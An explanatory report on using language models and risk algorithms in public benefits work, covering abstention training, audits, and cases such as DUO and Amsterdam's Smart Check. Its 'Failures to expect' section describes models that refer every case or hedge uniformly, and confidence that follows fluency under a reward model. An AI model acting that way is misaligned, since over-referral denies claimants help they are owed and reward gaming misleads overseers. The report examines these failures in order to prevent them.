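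In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to abstain. They trained it on general questions and also tested it on biomedical ones.

| Method | General: right / abstained / wrong | Biomedical: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 39% / 6% / 55% | 56% / 0% / 44% |
| +1 for right answers only | 56% / 0% / 44% | 66% / 0% / 34% |
| +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 35% / 54% / 12% | 39% / 57% / 4% |
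| KARL | 43% / 41% / 17% | 58% / 33% / 10% |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. The fixed penalty cut wrong answers sharply but also removed many right ones. KARL recovers some of them by rewarding abstention only if none of the model's attempts at a question was right. This rule would be too lenient for benefits work, because a single lucky attempt counts as a reason to answer. Of the general questions it answered, the KARL model still got 28% wrong.

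An abstention is more useful to a caseworker if it names the missing fact. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model earned 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing, but lost a point for abstaining on an answerable one. After training, it abstained on 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly explained the problem on 55% of them, up from under 1%. It also abstained on 20% of answerable questions, slightly more than before. On two tests it had not been trained for, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40% and from 82% to 91%.

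It may be easier to leave the model unchanged and train a second component, a selector, to decide which of its answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training the model itself, using Qwen3-14B. The selector released answers to 31% of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, released answers to 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. The reinforcement learning variations tested gave no consistent gains. If the model answers in every attempt at a question, there is no abstention to compare those answers with, so the size of the penalty for wrong answers has no effect.

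The selector did not transfer well to a second set of questions. It released fewer than 10% of answers, and 43% of those were wrong, so it scored worse than it would have by abstaining every time. An agency that trained a selector on SNAP questions would therefore have to test it again before using it for unemployment claims.

None of these experiments trained a model on benefits cases, and all used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

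### A training set for benefits work

A training set for a benefits assistant could combine five kinds of item:

| Item | Example | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy question with an expert-checked answer | Can a 67-year-old in California deduct the bus fare to a medical appointment? | "Yes", with the rule |
| The same case without one decisive fact | The question does not give the person's age or say whether they have a disability | Ask for both |
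| Conflicting documents | The worker reports a layoff and the employer reports a resignation | Set out both accounts and refer the claim |
| Recent rule change | The same claim, dated before and after an income limit rose | Apply the limit in force on each date |
| Irrelevant difference | Two identical claims under different names | The same answer and confidence |

Researchers have already produced most of this material, mainly to test models. Gosciak and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft the 770 SNAP questions behind their Los Angeles experiment and had two auditing experts independently confirm each answer. The right answer to 25 of the questions depends on a client's characteristics, such as age or disability. A training set needs questions like these alongside questions with irrelevant differences, or the model may learn to ignore age even when the rule depends on it.

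*Learning When Not to Decide*, by Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), is the best source for missing facts and conflicts. The researchers worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance, and left one to four decisive facts out of 56% of them. Under their rules, a fact nobody has stated remains unknown, and a conflict between worker and employer counts as a gap if it could change the outcome. A tax test from DAPLab at Columbia University goes further by giving the missing facts to a simulated taxpayer, who reveals them only if the model asks the right question.

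*GT-FENG* (2026) tests how nine models handle rule changes by asking them about Medicaid and unemployment insurance amounts that vary by date and state. It checks whether a wrong answer would have been right at another time, which separates outdated knowledge from other mistakes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests whether irrelevant differences, such as the way a user talks, change a model's answers. It includes questions on 50 American benefits, with one eligible and one ineligible person for each.

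Damani and colleagues found that removing decisive evidence worked as a training method for general questions, but combining all five kinds of item to train a benefits model is still a proposal. A developer who tried it should put all versions of a case in either the training set or the test set, because a model that has seen the complete case could fill in the missing fact from memory. The developer should also reserve some rule changes for testing. If 56% of training cases lack a fact but only 20% of real ones do, the model may learn to expect gaps and refer too many claims.

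### Failures to expect

The simplest way for a model to avoid mistakes is to refer everything. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the model loses 2 points per answer on average, so it should never answer. Too large a reward for abstaining can have a similar effect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded a small model for solving school maths problems and also for saying "I don't know". When the reward for abstaining was too high compared with the reward for a right answer, the trained model answered at most 20% of the problems, even though about 70% of its answers had been right before training.

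Gao and colleagues explain how a model can fall into this "abstention trap" even with a mild penalty for wrong answers. Early in training, the model's attempts at many questions include only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores better than answering wrongly, so the model abstains more often, until it no longer produces right answers to learn from. A developer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves, and can also deduct points for needless referrals. When Liang and colleagues removed that deduction, their model abstained on 36% of answerable questions instead of 20%.

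A model can also answer every question but hedge each time. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on half its questions and 45% on the rest. It could report 70% every time and be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful, like the risk model that gave every claim 21%. The squared-error reward is higher if the model reports 95% and 45% separately, but only by about 0.06 points per answer. Prompts can also lead to uniform hedging. Under an example SNAP prompt in Jo and colleagues' study, the model must add a disclaimer to any answer with significant implications, including answers about eligibility, so nearly every answer about a benefit would carry the same warning.

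A model's confidence may track the fluency of its answers instead of their accuracy if the scoring favours answers that sound good. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that this can happen when the scores come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Scoring against known answers is safer but can also go wrong. Terven and colleagues used a program that accepted only exact matches, and when they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Training on such scores would teach a model to doubt correct answers. An agency should have experts check a sample of the scores before training starts.

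The hardest failure to notice is a model that accurately learns past officials' errors. Suppose caseworkers wrongly counted loans as income in 80% of old files. A model trained to predict their decisions would score best by answering that a loan is income, with 80% confidence. Its calibration would look perfect because the reward measures agreement with the files, not the law. For this reason, Robodebt's debts and the Dutch decisions based on unanswered letters would have been dangerous training data. Old files also lack outcomes for the cases nobody checked. The training answers should come from experts who have checked the evidence and the rule, and corrected appeals are a good source of difficult cases.

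### Are prompts, retrieval or rules enough?

Training is expensive, so an agency should first test what it can achieve without it. Afane and colleagues gave four AI systems the relevant Colorado law and guidance through retrieval, which finds passages and adds them to the prompt. The systems correctly withheld a decision in an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the claimant as ineligible in 68% of them, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

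| System | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 84% | 8% |
| With detailed instructions as well | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 85% | 30% |
| With detailed instructions as well | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

Detailed instructions made GPT-5.2 much better at noticing gaps, but it also declined to decide many cases it could have decided. SPEC, the researchers' own method, avoided most of this trade-off by splitting the task into steps. One copy of the model lists the legal requirements, and a second compares each with the stated facts. A third reviews that work and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. The system gives a decision only if no such gap remains. Without the separate reviewer, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70%. Newer models may need less help, and real files are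 messier than cases with facts deliberately removed, so an agency would have to repeat the test on its own claims.

SPEC needs no training, but evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether prompting is enough. Asking Damani and colleagues' conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34, while training with their reward reduced it to 3. When Terven and colleagues told an untrained model to answer trivia questions only above a stated confidence, it answered 79% of them and got 43% of those wrong. But in Liang and colleagues' study, five examples in the prompt raised a small model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, close to the 68% achieved by training. Given the same examples, a model about ten times larger explained the missing information more often than the trained model and abstained less often on answerable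 questions. Training therefore makes most sense for an agency that has to run a small model itself, as Colorado did for its question-drafting tool.

Retrieval lets a model consult an agency's current manual, which can be updated overnight, instead of relying on rules it learned in training, which go out of date. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of SNAP guidance, how well models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew. The best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions correctly. Vals AI has since retired the test because performance on it has saturated. Even with retrieval, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model trained to guess will still guess when its search finds nothing useful.

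A separate rules engine is better for calculations and fixed limits, because the same facts always give the same result and anyone can inspect the code. It can also show which fact is missing. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the eligibility rules for 82 New York City benefits into code. The program starts with an empty record and stops when it reaches a missing fact. The language model then asks the claimant for that fact, adds the reply to the record and runs the program again. This raised GPT-4o's score from 35.7 to 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding the eligible people with not wrongly including others. The result was still poor, partly because the model sometimes wrote faulty code.

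The tool described in *PeerCoPilot* (2025) relies less on the model. GPT-4 extracts details such as age, income and savings from a person's description, and fixed formulas assess eligibility. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) found that translating tax rules into logic programs in advance, and showing the model examples of similar cases, greatly improved accuracy and cut costs.

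A rules engine cannot decide whether Rosa's last four weeks are typical, but it could calculate that she would receive $24 under one interpretation and $81 under the other. A model that checks for missing information could then generate a question about her winter hours, and the caseworker could choose which period to use and record the reason.

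## Auditing a system before and after it is used

Even if software prompts for Rosa's winter hours, she could lose money she is owed. The caseworker might ignore the prompt, or the agency might send its letter to an old address. To find such failures, auditors have to follow cases from the data the agency collected to the amount it finally paid.

Suppose a risk model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 eligible claimants. The agency writes to all 50 and stops the benefits of the 20 who don't reply. Staff review the other 30 and wrongly stop benefits for three. Of the 23 people who lose their benefits, 20 lose them because of the agency's rule for claimants who don't reply. A developer who tested only the model would correctly report that it clears 95% of eligible claimants, but would miss the effect of that rule.

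### Checking cases nobody suspected

Agencies mostly check cases that look suspicious, so they learn little about the rest. In the earlier base-rate example, the model flagged 6,300 of 100,000 claims and missed 600 serious errors among the others. Caseworkers who opened only flagged files would never see those 600 errors, so the agency has to check some cases at random to estimate what share of all errors the model catches.

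Suppose auditors check 300 random cases and find no errors. If 1% of all cases were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives approximately the same limit.) The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 2%.

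Auditors need larger samples to estimate how often rare errors occur. If they checked 300 of the 93,700 unflagged claims, they would expect to find about two errors. The error rate could then still be as high as about 2.1%, or nearly 2,000 missed errors, more than the 1,400 the model caught. If they checked 3,000 claims and found 19 errors, the upper limit would fall to about 870 missed errors.

Each group also needs its own sample. If 14% of claimants have irregular pay, a random sample of 300 will include about 42 of them. Finding no errors among those 42 shows only that the error rate for irregular earners is below about 7%. To get the same assurance for irregular earners as for everyone, the agency has to check 300 of them. It must then weight the results by each group's share of claimants. If 9% of awards to irregular earners are wrong and 2% of the rest, the overall rate is about 3%,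 not the simple average of 5.5%.

Uneven checking can also make one group look more dishonest than another. Suppose 3% of people in each of two groups of 10,000 claim money they are not entitled to. An agency that checks 2,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second will find 60 cases in the first and 15 in the second. If a developer labeled everyone else as honest, a model trained on those labels would rate the first group as four times as risky.

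Random checks burden people who are not suspected of anything. An agency can limit the harm by continuing their payments during the check and doing most of the work from its own records. At $60 per review, the figure used earlier, 300 checks would cost $18,000.

### What SNAP audits find and miss

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports* explains that the monthly SNAP audits use two random samples, one of households receiving benefits and one of households whose benefits the state denied, suspended or ended. According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff review about half of those again.

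The second review matters because states have a financial interest in reporting few errors. After examining the integrity of the states' audits, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service decided not to report national payment error rates for 2015 and 2016.

The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together so they cannot cancel out. In fiscal year 2025, overpayments were 9.28% of benefits and underpayments were 1.33%, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. Neither figure includes wrongful refusals.

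The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that the separate error rate for refusals also counts correct refusals with faulty notices, which makes the rate hard to interpret. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) overlooks this when it says that states with a rate above 50% wrongly turned away more than half of eligible people. Nationally, reviewers found in 2023 that 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were unclear.

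The rate also misses some people who lost out on benefits. Missouri refused applicants who could not get through for an interview, and FRAC says such refusals count as correct. Someone who gives up before applying is in neither sample. A state could look for some of these people by phoning a random sample of those it refused over a missed interview, interviewing them and working out what they would have received.

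These audits are too slow to catch a faulty new model, because an agency that has just changed its system needs results within weeks. USDA published the payment error rates for fiscal year 2025 in late June 2026, almost nine months after the year ended.

### A student grant rule that nobody evaluated

The Dutch agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a points rule to help choose whose address to check. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got more points, and a score of 60 or more out of 180 counted as high risk. Caseworkers then selected students for investigation, which could include an unannounced home visit. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the system.

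DUO did not collect data on students' origins. After reports of discrimination, it asked the national statistics office to link its records to country of birth and release only group totals. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used totals covering more than 300,000 students to compare which groups were present at each step, from the risk score to the appeal. Its *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* reports that the rule was biased against students with a non-European migration background and that caseworkers' manual selection reinforced the bias. A test of the rule alone would have missed the bias that caseworkers added. DUO had found more misuse among these students, mainly because it inspected them more.

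*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether software could have detected the problem without data on origin. The software repeatedly splits students into clusters that differ in how often the rule rated them high risk. The researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data and used the other 20% to check whether the differences were due to chance.

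| Cluster (2014 data) | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The program sorted students by the same three characteristics that the rule used, so it was likely to find clusters with different scores. The program can point auditors to groups worth investigating, but auditors still need data on students' origin to learn who is in those groups.

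Holstege and colleagues showed that the rule treated groups differently, but they could not measure how often it was right, including how many of its high-risk ratings were justified. Their data covered 298,882 students, but the true outcome was available only for the 3,179 (about 1%) whom DUO had reviewed manually.

The government apologised in 2024 and announced a €61 million compensation plan. That November, the education minister promised to reverse every decision based on the system.

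### A model that passed its tests and failed its trial

Amsterdam took much more care with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

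Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in every group, but the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

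The developers then gave less weight in training to past cases in which investigators had found problems with non-Western applicants, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. This removed most of the gap. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

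In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often than non-parents, a bias the city had not checked for.

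The threshold probably explains much of the excess. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applications. If 50% of training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving it. An even chance would require a score of 0.93. The city could have fixed the threshold easily, but the new bias was harder to explain.

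Chance may account for some of the difference in error rates between groups. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or 22% more. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A trial of 1,600 people is large enough to reveal a badly set threshold but may be too small to show whether the model is biased.

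Whether a system appears biased also depends on the measure. In tests, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. If groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, equalising one measure will usually make another worse. An agency should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results.

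Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project's staff wanted to continue for about another year, but they could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, and Groot Wassink later said that continuing would have been very hard to justify. The city's own pages are more favorable to the pilot. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still says it can judge applications better than staff.

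Applicants then went back to a process that the city had found to be biased in its own tests. A decision to stop a model is easier to defend if the agency has also measured and improved the process that will replace it.

### Equal totals, unequal stages

Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, matches people to jobs and does not decide benefits, but it also combines purchased software with staff judgment. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The audit covered seven stages: an employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, the analyst turns it into keywords, the analyst searches the TalentClue platform, the platform returns profiles, the analyst makes a shortlist, and the employer chooses.

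Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who compared only those totals would have called the process fair. The shortlists were less equal:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
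| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

In 15 of 20 sectors, the process also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than it did men. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data, perhaps because someone removed their records.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the software, the analysts or differences between candidates caused these gaps. The agency had no record of the keywords analysts used or the candidates the platform left out, and the vendor did not disclose how it ranked people. Data on qualifications were missing too. A benefits agency with such incomplete records could find that it refuses one group more often without being able to tell which step to fix.

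The result of an audit can also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. If the agency had audited only at launch, it would not have known how it was treating people five years later.

### Results that should stop a system

An agency should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because staff and ministers may be committed to the system by the time a problem appears. The limits below are proposals, and an agency could defend different ones if it published them before testing.

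| Test | How to run it | Result that should stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration by group | In each group, audit 300 random claims with a predicted 30% chance of error | Fewer than 74 or more than 106 contain an error |
| Missing fact | Remove a decisive fact from 300 cases with known answers | Any recommendation to refuse, cut, stop or reclaim a benefit |
| Rewording | Rewrite 300 cases without changing the facts | The recommendation changes in more than three |
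| Reconstruction | Give new staff the records of 300 old adverse decisions | They cannot reproduce more than three |
| Overrides | Plant 100 wrong recommendations in copies of closed cases | Reviewers correct fewer than 80 |
| Repayment | Time each step after staff confirm an error | Similar cases continue for more than a day, or repayment takes more than 30 days |

A perfectly calibrated model would fail the calibration test about 4% of the time by chance. An agency that tested such a model every month for one group would have a roughly 40% chance of at least one false alarm a year. After a failed test, the agency should pause adverse decisions for that group and draw a second sample before abandoning the model.

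The missing-fact test is strict because Robodebt and MiDAS took money from people based on facts nobody had established. The best systems tested by Afane and colleagues still gave a decision in about one in ten incomplete unemployment cases, so they might well fail the test. A system could pass by referring every case to a person, so the agency should also check that it gives a decision in most complete cases.

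When the agency rewords a case, it should change the claimant's name too. It should also run each case several times with identical wording, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. If more than three recommendations change across these identical runs, the system is too unstable to use.

Reviewers' override and agreement rates in live cases are informative only alongside an independent error rate from random audits. A sudden fall in overrides may mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Testing whether staff catch planted mistakes can show which.

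An agency is not ready to take money from people automatically until it can repay them quickly. It can test this before launch by entering a false debt for an invented claimant and timing how long staff take to cancel it, find similar cases and issue a refund. After Australia's employment department paused its unlawful cancellations of people's payments, it took 11 months to first write to those affected.

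Most of these tests can run on old cases before launch. The agency should then run the system alongside its existing process without affecting anyone, as Amsterdam first did, and follow that with a small live trial. After launch, it should audit random cases every month and repeat the other tests whenever the rules, the model or the staffing changes. If the agency stops the system, it must also stop the adverse decisions the system supports and continue payments.

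### Who should audit, and with what access

Agency staff can test a system often because they already have the files. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that outsiders tend not to trust internal audits and seldom see the results. An independent auditor could recheck part of the agency's sample, as federal reviewers do for SNAP, and publish the results.

Whoever pays for an audit can limit what it covers. The funding for the Barcelona audit restricted it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell did not assess privacy or reliability. The paper recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers, and its author works for Eticas, which audits algorithms.

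Outside auditors need the model, the threshold, the decision records and the true outcomes of a random sample of cases. Without the outcomes, they can learn very little about accuracy. In Rotterdam, for example, Lighthouse Reports could test whether women received higher risk scores than men, but not whether investigators had found fraud among women more often. Auditors also need permission to contact claimants, since a file may not show that a letter never arrived.

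Amsterdam gave the same journalists better access without sharing anyone's personal data. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and returned only totals for eight demographic groupings. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not reproduce how it had originally split cases into training and test data. A public auditor with a legal right to inspect the records could check them directly instead of relying on the city's totals.

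### Can an audit make a bad idea respectable?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, believed that no amount of testing could make Smart Check acceptable. He acknowledged that the city had used every recommended safeguard, but said it had applied them to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", as quoted by the Pulitzer Center. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had both approved the project. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had asked the city to abandon it in March 2022, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and told its elected council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

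Audits can also become a formality. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits reported passing results. Employers with worse results may not have published them.

The strongest reply to the fear that audits legitimise a system is that Amsterdam's tests led the city to stop using its own. The tests also exposed bias among caseworkers that might otherwise have gone unmeasured. DUO did not evaluate its rule and used it for more than a decade. Without audits, claimants would have less evidence against a system.

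But an audit can only compare a system with a chosen standard. It cannot determine whether a city should profile welfare applicants at all, or whether the roughly €500,000 Amsterdam spent would have done more good paying staff to talk to them. Amnesty International wants governments to treat risk profiling as "prohibited, unless" they can guarantee that it will not discriminate. That would put the burden of proof on the agency, though testing a sample of cases cannot provide such a guarantee. A more workable rule would require elected representatives to hear from claimants and approve the system's purpose before development starts, then vote again once they have the results of a trial.

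De Zwart would rather see an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That system would also need auditing, but its false alarms would mostly result in people getting an unnecessary letter rather than being investigated.
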